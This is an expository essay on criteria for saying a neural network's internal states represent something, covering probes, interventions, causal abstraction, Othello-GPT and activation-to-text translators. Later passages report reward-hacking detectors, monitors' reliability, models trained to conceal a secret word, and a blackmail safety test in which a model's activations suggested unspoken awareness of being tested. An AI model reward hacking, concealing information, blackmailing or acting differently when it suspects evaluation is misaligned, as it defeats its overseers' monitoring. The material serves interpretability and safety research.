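# When does an internal state represent the world? Criteria for neural networks and forward models

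## What it means to say that a network represents something

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map, sentence or photograph does. Researchers in neuroscience, artificial intelligence and philosophy also use the word for states inside a brain or a machine. For example, a pattern of firing in a rat's brain might stand for a place in a maze, and a list of numbers inside a computer program might stand for a word's part of speech. Researchers appeal to these representations to explain behaviour. If a rat turns the wrong way, or a program gets a sentence wrong, the explanation may be that an internal state represented the world incorrectly.

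There is no agreed test for whether a network represents something. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, report "a marked lack of agreement" across these fields over what representation means. The disagreement affects artificial neural networks, where a researcher can record every number and still not know what any of them stands for. It also affects forward models, which are mechanisms in brains and robots that predict the results of a movement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, use "internal state" for anything one can measure inside such a system. The term is useful because it leaves open whether the state represents anything.

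### Activations and layers

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing anything below a threshold with zero. It passes on the resulting number, called its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) characterises a network by its architecture, an objective function that measures how well it does its task, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights to improve the score. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to. One network that learned to recognise objects developed units that respond to dog faces and floppy ears, though Poldrack cautions that such labels are approximate because the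 numerical parameters ultimately define a unit's function.

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a vector, which each layer updates using the vectors of other tokens. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes the network as two parts, divided at a chosen layer. The first part turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and the second turns *h(s)* into the output. Whether the model represents a property *Z* of its input, such as a word's part of speech, depends on how *h(s)* relates to *Z* and what the second part does with *h(s)*.

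### Two senses of the word

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "intermediate activation". In this usage, any *h(s)* that the network computes from *s* counts as a representation of *s*. Similarly, computer scientists have long said that 1000 represents the number 8 in binary, meaning only that a machine stores the number in that format. Deep learning is also called "representation learning" because its practitioners want formats that make a task easier. For example, finding the objects in a photograph is easier once an earlier layer has marked the edges than it is from a grid of grey levels.

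Philosophers of cognitive science use a stricter definition. For them, a representation is a state that stands for something, accurately or inaccurately, and helps explain what a system does. Harding ties this sense to the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented *Z*. Many everyday explanations of how language models behave depend on this sense of the word, though an engineer may not care about it.

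Harding's example concerns BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose researchers train it further to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, using a labelled collection called the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. They attach a small classifier to the top of the network, which takes the final layer's activation above the first token and outputs a probability for each label. BERT then rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", which is perfectly good English. A researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. (The case is a toy one, and Harding expects the real cause of any such error to be much more complicated.)

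This proposal needs a stronger sense of "representation" than the engineering one, because BERT computes an activation for "waltzes" whether it gets the sentence right or wrong. For the proposal to be true, some state inside BERT must stand for the word's part of speech, that state must have been wrong on this occasion, and the error must have led BERT to reject the sentence. Claims about bias have the same structure. Suppose GPT-3 interprets "he" in "The doctor told the patient he was unwell" as the doctor, but interprets "she" in the same position as the patient. One may suspect that it represents the doctor as male. Engineers who try to remove a bias from a model's internal states rely on such a claim.

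All such explanations could turn out to be false. Harding finds it compelling that current models represent linguistic properties, but allows that they may not, in which case the only true accounts of a model would describe either its arithmetic or which inputs give which outputs. Even debating this question requires knowing what it would mean for a model to represent something.

### Vehicle and content

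The word "representation" can refer to both a vehicle and its content, which philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what it conveys about the thing it stands for. In the case of "waltzes", the proposed vehicle is the activation at that word's position in some layer of BERT, several hundred numbers long, and the content is that this word is a verb. Later layers multiply and add the vehicle's numbers, so any influence the content has must come through those numbers. Strictly speaking, Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. That seems sensible, since a researcher can learn little from a single vector without comparing it to vectors for other nouns and verbs.

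Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, often blur the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay addressed to them, traces one confusion to the word "feature". In a 2020 paper on image networks, Olah and colleagues wrote that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", but they also used the word for parts of the picture when they described neurons that recognise "dog related features". With the distinction in place, researchers can ask separately what a network represents (dogs, or merely fluffy things) and which part of the network represents it (single units, or directions in the space of activations). An experiment can answer either question and leave the other open. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*,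 Mace complains that they often define their vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes or some other pattern of activity.

### The job description challenge

Naming a vehicle and a content gives no reason to think that the state represents anything. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) posed what he called the job description challenge, which is that anyone who calls a state a representation must show that it functions as one. The opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, gives the example of a biologist who posits a pump in some organ. If the structure turns out only to absorb a chemical, the theory has posited a sponge, even though the biologist calls it a pump.

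A definition of representation can look precise and still include things that are not representations. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed that X designates Y for a given process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and its behaviour then depends on what else he has eaten. Under Newell's definition the beer would designate the earlier meal, but it does not stand for that meal.

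Heart rate rises and falls with excitement reliably enough that an observer could estimate one from the other. In the loosest sense of the word, which Baker and colleagues record, it therefore represents excitement. But a fast heartbeat moves blood faster, and it would do that just as well if it had no connection with excitement. A traveller using a map, by contrast, turns left because the map shows a bridge on the left. If the mapmaker put the bridge in the wrong place, the traveller reaches the bank and can't cross, and the explanation has to mention what the map showed. Having the right shape is not enough to make something a map. Ramsey observes that driftwood on an empty beach represents nothing, even if it happens to lie in the form of a route to a nearby lake, until someone uses it as a map.

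The challenge is also separate from the question of what determines a state's content. The direction of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, and that dependence determines the needle's content. The needle functions as a representation because people use it to navigate. Someone could understand how magnetism moves the needle without knowing about this use.

The traveller makes the comparison awkward, because a map needs a reader with a mind. A theory of brains or networks that puts a small reader inside the system must then explain that reader. Ramsey asks for a mechanical or computational account of how a state's content matters to what the system does with it, and the account must not count every cause as a representation. He thought that internal models, which a system runs to reason about something else, could meet this demand, but that mere detectors could not. He classed most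 of the so-called representations in the neural networks of the time as detectors.

Others dispute Ramsey's verdict. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) lists four philosophers who think he dismissed detectors too quickly, and Poldrack argues that modern image networks do meet the job description challenge. Grush (2008), in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, objected that Ramsey had left out forward models, which meet his own standard.

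### Three levels of claim

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "represent" to make claims of different strengths. Baker and colleagues sort these claims into three levels, and BERT's trouble with "waltzes" illustrates what each level would require.

At Level 1, representations are information. A state represents a thing if it depends statistically on that thing and the dependence is not spurious, so BERT's activations represent part of speech if they differ systematically between nouns and verbs. With this definition, researchers can ask mathematical questions about a layer, such as whether it keeps all the information a task needs and whether it discards the rest, without settling philosophical ones. It also gives neuroscientists a starting point, because they can measure how a neuron's firing depends on a stimulus.

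Level 1 does not account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, so Level 1 gives no way to identify the mistake. It also does not determine what exactly a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three. At this level, even an effect represents its cause, so green leaves represent past sunshine.

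At Level 2, a representation must carry usable information. The information should be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that a downstream process could use, and usually both. For example, the retina carries information about which object is in view, but in a form too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. Later stages of visual processing make it accessible to a linear decoder, which only weights and adds activity. Researchers can look for where in a system a piece of information becomes easy to read, typically by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the system's internal states. If a linear probe can tell nouns from verbs at some layer of BERT, that layer represents part of speech at Level 2. This also explains the purpose of the intervening layers, which can put information about the input into a better format even though they cannot add to it.

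Level 2 is weak because the answer may depend on which task and decoder the researcher chooses, and it provides no way to tell which choice is right. A probe can also succeed on information that the rest of the system ignores. Baker and colleagues cite experimental evidence that some decodable information in the brain has no effect on behaviour.

At Level 3, representations are states that the system uses. When a monkey judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about motion. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's decision. The corresponding experiment on BERT would change the activation at "waltzes" from the value typical of a verb to the value typical of a noun and test whether the model now accepts the sentence. Such interventions are far easier in an artificial network,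 where a researcher can set any number, than in a brain, where stimulation usually affects a whole region.

Level 3 can show that a state has effects without showing what the state represents. For example, cells in a frog's optic tectum respond to moving dark spots and drive its strike at prey, but researchers still disagree about whether the cells represent food or small moving objects. Level 3 also excludes states that are not yet in use. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored something that will matter once they learn the language, and Level 2 handles that case better.

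Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels because each suits different research. But it is hard to explain a particular error without Level 3. The proposal about "waltzes" is meant to explain why BERT rejected the sentence, and a noun-verb distinction can explain the rejection only if it contributed to it.

The same point matters to anyone who reads a model's internal states to predict or check its behaviour. A readout can be accurate in every test and still track a state that the behaviour does not depend on. The behaviour may then change while the readout stays the same.

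Five criteria recur in arguments over whether a state represents something. The state should carry information about the thing, meaning that the two vary together. The system should use that information, so that changing the state changes what the system does. The state should be able to be wrong, as BERT's supposedly was about "waltzes". Relations among the states should match relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. And the states should be able to run without outside feedback, as a forward model can when the senses are cut off. Harding treats the first three criteria as building blocks for a theory but does not call them necessary and sufficient conditions.

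## Carrying information about the world

Carrying information is the easiest of the five criteria to state exactly and to meet. If BERT's activations carry information about part of speech, someone who sees only the activation for a hidden word should guess its part of speech better than someone who sees nothing. Information theory gives a measure of how much better.

### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a property *Z* before looking at anything. If each value *z* has probability *p(z)*, the entropy in bits is

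H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A yes/no property with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. A property that holds 99% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because the guess "yes" is nearly always right. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation *h* is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

The mutual information between an activation and a property *Z* is zero when the two are independent, and it equals the entropy H(Z) when the activation fully determines *Z*. As a first step, Harding proposes that activations bear information about *Z* when this mutual information is high enough.

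Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern of activations over many inputs. A single activation is a constant, so it has zero mutual information with everything. To call one activation informative, a researcher has to choose a decoder, and Harding then measures the information by how certain the decoder's prediction is. If a decoder wrongly gives "waltzes" a 99% chance of being a verb, the activation still counts as highly informative relative to that decoder.

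### How a probe works

Researchers cannot calculate H(Z|h) directly for a vector of several hundred numbers, because they would need the true probability of every label given every possible activation. They estimate it by training a probe, which takes in an activation and outputs a probability for each label. To get data for the probe, they run the network on labelled sentences and pair the activation at each word with the correct label. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. The researchers then test the probe on pairs it did not see in training, because it may have memorised the ones it did.

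The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. When each word has one correct label, this is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The loss on a word is 0 bits when *q* is 1, 1 bit when *q* is 0.5, and large when the probe gives nearly all the probability to a wrong label.

The best possible probe would output the true probabilities given the activation, and its expected loss would be exactly H(Z|h). Any other probe has an additional loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and its own, which is never negative. The expected loss of any probe is therefore at least H(Z|h), and so

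I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss.

Suppose that half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and that a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits. (A probe that assigned the right answer a probability of 81% every time would score about this.) The activations then carry at least 0.7 of the possible 1 bit. They may carry more, which a better probe could reveal. The test set must be large enough for the average loss on it to be close to the expected loss.

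The bound works in only one direction, so a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing. A low loss is also informative only in comparison with H(Z). For the property that holds 99% of the time, a probe that ignores the activation and always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has a loss of only 0.08 bits. This equals H(Z), so the low loss is no evidence that the activation carries information about the property.

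### Why information is cheap

Later layers cannot add to the information in the input *s*, so a layer's state *h* carries no more information about a property *Z* than the input does, or I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s). The words of a sentence carry at least as much information about its grammar as any layer of BERT, and the retina carries at least as much information about a scene as the visual areas that work from its signals. If carrying information were enough for representation, the raw input would always be the best representation, and later stages would have nothing to contribute.

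Later layers can also keep most of what they receive. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from the activations in one layer of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Given the activations at every token, it recovered the text with high fidelity. A layer that preserves the text carries information about anything the text determines, including how many times the letter "e" occurs in it. Few people would say that Llama represents all of these things.

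Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning I(Z;h) = I(h;Z). As Baker and colleagues point out, if information were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects as well as being represented by them, and past sunshine would represent green leaves. But a mountain doesn't represent a photograph of it, even though the photograph represents the mountain. Mutual information also doesn't determine which of several properties a state represents when those properties occur together, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the disjunction problem.

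### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, and a powerful one can learn the task from its labelled examples. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, much as it could from the raw text. Testing the probe on new sentences does not expose this memorisation, because the same words recur.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because the tags were random, the network could not have learned them, and a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

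In ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe on the first layer reached about 97% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71% on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer also reached about 97% on the real task, but it scored about 93% on the random tags. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore about 26 points for the linear probe and under 5 for the other. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently, with probes slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

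The lower bound holds even when selectivity is low. If a probe predicts real parts of speech on unseen sentences, the activations carry that information, however the probe extracts it. Control tasks instead cast doubt on the further claim that the network itself has sorted words into nouns and verbs. Harding therefore suggests preferring the simplest probes that reach a given level of success.

In 2019 researchers mostly used probes to find out which layers encoded which linguistic properties. They now also use them to monitor models as they run. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes to detect it in real time. For this purpose a correlation may be enough, provided it holds up in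 new situations.

Some newer readouts start from the model's own computations instead of a set of labels. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians, which are tables of how much each later activation changes when an earlier one changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting a layer's activations into clusters, fitting a Jacobian to each cluster, and combining the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. Their version, which is still a single linear map at each layer, more reliably identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

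### Usable format

Researchers prefer linear readouts partly because a linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, as a unit in the network does. If the probe can decode a property, a unit in the next layer could decode it in one step. Harding describes probes as proxies for the ways the rest of the network might decode the information. The proxies should therefore be linear if the rest of the network is linear, but Harding regards the choice of proxies for nonlinear networks as an open problem.

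Harding also mentions a variant of mutual information that includes this restriction. The researcher fixes a family of decoders, such as all linear ones, and measures how much the best decoder in the family can reduce the uncertainty about *Z*. Unlike mutual information, this quantity, called usable information, can increase from one layer to the next. Neuroscientists say that the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area in primates, represents the kinds of objects in view partly because a linear decoder can read them from its activity.

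Information can be usable without being useful for the current task. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze. A linear decoder could read the texture of the walls from the rat's internal states, but this information does not help the rat find the food. The texture would matter if the rat started looking for a place to climb out.

The linear test can be too strict. Suppose two units are each on or off with even odds, independently of each other, and the property is whether exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine the property, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Yet a linear probe can do no better than assign a probability of 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit, and the researcher would conclude that the probe had extracted no information. One more hidden layer is enough to compute the property easily, and most networks have many layers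 after the one under study.

Probing can also be too lax a test. Activations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so even a linear probe has room to fit arbitrary labels. One reached 71% accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The network may also not use the information the probe reads, and only intervening on the activations can show whether it does. Probing also requires someone to choose the property in advance, unlike methods that compare the geometry of two models' activations.

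### Translating activations into sentences

Newer tools let a researcher ask about an activation in ordinary language. *LatentQA* (2026) trains one language model to answer open-ended questions about another's activations, using a collection of activations paired with questions and answers. An older method, Patchscopes, often needs no training. It inserts an activation into a model that is processing a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model completes the sentence. In both methods, a second model, or a second copy of the same one, translates the activation into words.

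Activation oracles build on the LatentQA approach. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe the standard training as a mixture of conversational questions, yes/no classification and prediction of the text before or after the activations. These oracles often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. Better training data and activations from several layers reduced both problems, though the oracles still hallucinated frequently. Bauer and colleagues also gave the oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

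Training a natural language autoencoder doesn't require answers written in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards a small squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. They measured reconstruction with a score that is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect match. The pair scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on written summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training.

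Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains the reason for this score. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly, and the company treats an explanation as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction of the activation. But a high score again shows only that the text carries information about the activation, which it could do in a private code even if its sentences were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the words' ordinary meanings.

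The explanations still contained many false claims. One explanation, for a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show these patterns only for claims about the input, because they could check those against the text but had no such way to check claims about the model's internal processing.

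### Where the content of the sentences comes from

A translator model already contains a great deal of information about the world. If it decodes an activation as "dollar", the model under study may have retrieved the currency of the United States, or the activation may have encoded only "United States" and the translator supplied the rest. An ordinary probe does not have this problem, because all its information about the world comes from its training labels.

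Li and colleagues tested this first by giving Llama 3.1 the original text and a question, but no activations. They compared its answers with those of a LatentQA-style translator, built from the same model, that received activations instead of the text. Both averaged 64% over six kinds of factual question, including currencies and athletes' sports. With Ministral, the averages were 68% from the text alone and 61% from the translator. Answers based on text reconstructed from the activations were about as accurate as the translator's on most of the questions. A good score on such questions therefore does not show that a translator has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input text.

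The researchers then made up people, trained a model on their biographies, and used a translator that had never seen the biographies to identify the people's attributes from the model's activations. When a person's name hinted at the answer, the translator identified their country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. When both the people and their attributes were entirely invented, the translator scored zero on all six attributes, although the model had learned them.

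The reverse experiment casts more doubt on the translator. Li and colleagues trained the translator on the invented facts and applied it to a model that had never learned them. A faithful translator should have found none of these facts in the model. Instead, the translator gave answers that matched them 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes, compared with 24% when both models had trained on such facts. Guesswork probably explains part of both figures, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers. Even so, the translator did no better when the model under study had learned the facts. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would be more faithful.

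Other results suggest that translators do get some information from activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations of the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26. Language models graded these answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such grades are noisy.

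Secret words give a cleaner test because the answer is known but does not appear in the text. Researchers train a model not to reveal a particular word, and an oracle has to identify it. The oracle in Bauer and colleagues' test was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on this kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples was the most trustworthy. If the user can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better. Agreement is weaker evidence outside such tests, since an oracle can also repeat its own assumptions consistently.

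Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their autoencoder to investigate whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested when it did not say so, a question with no known answer to check against. In one safety test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Its written reasoning did not mention any suspicion, but the explanations of its activations described a constructed scenario. Such explanations appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A translator could produce the same pattern if it recovered the text from the activations and did its own classification of whether the text looked like a test. In the third check, the researchers altered the activations directly and the explanations again changed as predicted, which is harder to explain that way.

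*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to limit what the translator can add by splitting its job between two models. The first turns the activation into text without being given the question, and the second answers the question from that text alone. The question therefore can't influence how the first model interprets the activation, though both models still draw on their own knowledge.

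Developers have a practical reason to persist with these tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. According to Lindsey's December statement, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

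## Being used by the system

The use criterion requires that the information a state carries about a property affect what the system does, in a way that helps explain how well the system performs its task. A successful probe is not enough to meet this criterion.

The experiments on area MT tested for this kind of effect. Baker and colleagues also cite the fusiform face area, which responds to faces. Electrical stimulation of this area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition but leaves other visual abilities intact. The effect does not have to change outward behaviour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that the animal never has reason to act on, but the memory system has still used it.

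A test of use has to connect the change in performance to one particular property. Scrambling a whole layer of BERT would ruin its judgments whatever that layer represented, so an effect on performance alone doesn't show that the model uses that property.

### Removing the information

Harding proposes such a test. Ideally, a researcher would erase only the information about a property *Z* that later layers get from the activation *h(s)*. But nobody knows how those layers decode *Z*, since they handle many properties in the same arithmetic and may never compute *Z* as a separate step. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers.

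The researcher first chooses a set of probes for *Z*. Each must predict *Z* successfully and be a plausible proxy for the later layers, which rules out probes that are much more complex than those layers or that succeed by memorising.

The researcher then looks for an edit *a* that makes every probe in the set less certain about *Z*:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) for every probe *g* in the set.

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities the probe assigns. If a probe assigns 95% to "noun" and 5% to "verb" before the edit, and 60% and 40% after it, H rises from about 0.29 bits to 0.97. The edit must work against the whole set of probes because the later layers might use *Z* in a form that one probe misses. The network would then perform normally after the edit, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it does not use *Z*.

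The edit must also leave other properties alone. For every other property *Y*, probes for *Y* should give nearly the same answers as before, which Harding measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.

Finally, the researcher runs the rest of the network from the edited activation. If the output gets worse by the task's own measure, the system was using the information about *Z* on that input.

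No experiment can check every plausible probe. Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample, which takes little compute because the large model does not have to run again. Another option is to zero out random parts of the activation while training a probe, so that the probe learns to find the information wherever the layer duplicates it.

The test is hardest to interpret in early layers. Later mechanisms may compensate for the edit, or the edit may push the activation so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely for unrelated reasons. Harding suggests using the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step early, to get a provisional prediction after each subsequent layer. Researchers can then see the edit's effect before many other computations have obscured it.

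### Leaving the rest unchanged

The condition on other properties is the hardest to meet, because the same few hundred numbers encode all of them. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT represents both the number of each noun (one man, several children) and the grammatical structure that connects the verb to "man". The researcher reduces the information about number, and BERT now gives the two verb forms about equal probability, as predicted. But the edit may also have scrambled the information about grammatical structure, and the result would look the same if BERT no longer connected the verb to "man".

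Choosing properties that are uncorrelated in the data does not avoid this problem, because they can still share a vehicle. A researcher also cannot train a probe for every property. Harding recommends controlling for any property that features in a plausible rival explanation, and otherwise keeping the edit as small as possible. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size also helps. If a random edit damages the output as much, the original result provides little evidence about *Z*. When two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

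Iterative null space projection, a common method for removing information, has trouble with both conditions. It trains a linear probe, removes from the activations the directions that the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until linear probes stop working. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so the method removes too little if the later layers are nonlinear too. It can also remove too much, because the directions that encode the part of speech of "waltzes" may overlap with those that encode the part of speech of "danced", and some overlap is unavoidable once a layer encodes more properties than it has dimensions.

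### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers can record an activation while a network processes one input and paste it into the same place while the network processes another, which avoids having to design an edit. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Because the network really produces the pasted state, it is less likely to be meaningless than a designed one.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher thinks it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in some state, and then adds *c*. The network outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and 19 when given 4, 6 and 9. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again but replaces the state with its value from the other run. If the researcher is right, the state now holds 10 instead of 3, and the network should output 10 + 3 = 13.

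If the state held *b* + *c* instead, the output would be 1 + 15 = 16. If it held only *a*, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network ignored the state, the output would stay at 6. A swap therefore helps to determine what the state contributes, which makes it more informative than removing the state, since removal would probably make the sum wrong under all of these hypotheses except the last. The output for one pair of inputs could still match the prediction by coincidence, so researchers try many pairs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

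Causal abstraction generalises this to a whole algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement a computation. Let L be the network and H the proposed algorithm. A map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω matches each intervention *i* on the network with one on the algorithm. The requirement is that

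τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as when we make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that.

The main example is a task from research on animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm for this task has a variable B₁ for whether the objects in the first pair match and a variable B₂ for the second pair, and answers yes if B₁ equals B₂.

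In a small network that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand, no single unit corresponds to B₁. One unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the inputs match, so together they play the role of B₁. In one network trained on the task, researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of units, but they succeeded after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. The variables corresponded to directions in that space that involved many units.

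Geiger and colleagues connect this to Harding's criteria. Suppose the second pair are faces. In normal operation, B₂ correlates perfectly with whether the faces have the same expression, which satisfies the information criterion. The answer depends on B₂, and a wrong value would produce a wrong answer. This satisfies the use criterion and also gives a sense in which B₂ could be in error. A network that implements the algorithm has some state that plays the same causal role, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that this state inherits the content "these two match". The account takes as given what the inputs and outputs represent, and explains how the states in between acquire content from their place in the computation.

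Harding points out that testing one property cleanly with an interchange intervention requires two inputs that differ only in that property, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple cases such as exchanging "he" for "she". Even with a perfect pair, the researcher has to assume that the network represented the second input correctly and that it represents everything else about the two inputs in the same way. The second assumption would fail for a network that treats apparently identical inputs differently, which is often why researchers study it.

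### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiments of this kind, a network plays the board game Othello without receiving the board as input. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change the colour of discs placed much earlier.

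Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers, to continue lists of moves such as "D3". The model received no information about the rules or the shape of the board, so it would have to learn even that C4 is next to B4. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

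They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one. Training had evidently put information about the board into a form that a modest nonlinear probe could read.

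Li and colleagues edited this information to test whether the model used it. They chose one square, say a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They made this edit at the position of the latest move, in a middle layer and again in each layer after it. The edited board had a different set of legal moves. For a board with *N* legal moves, they took the model's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors. The model's predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors on the same edited boards.

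They repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is strong evidence of use, because the model could not have learned the right moves for these boards from its training games. The scoring also gives some protection against side effects, since an edit that corrupted other squares would usually change which moves the model predicted as legal elsewhere and raise the error count.

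Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white, while the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These labels switch every turn, so whether a disc is black depends on both its label and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot compute that combination, for the same reason that it cannot tell whether exactly one of two units is on. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for those trained on black and white.

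The discovery made editing much simpler. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" vector for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

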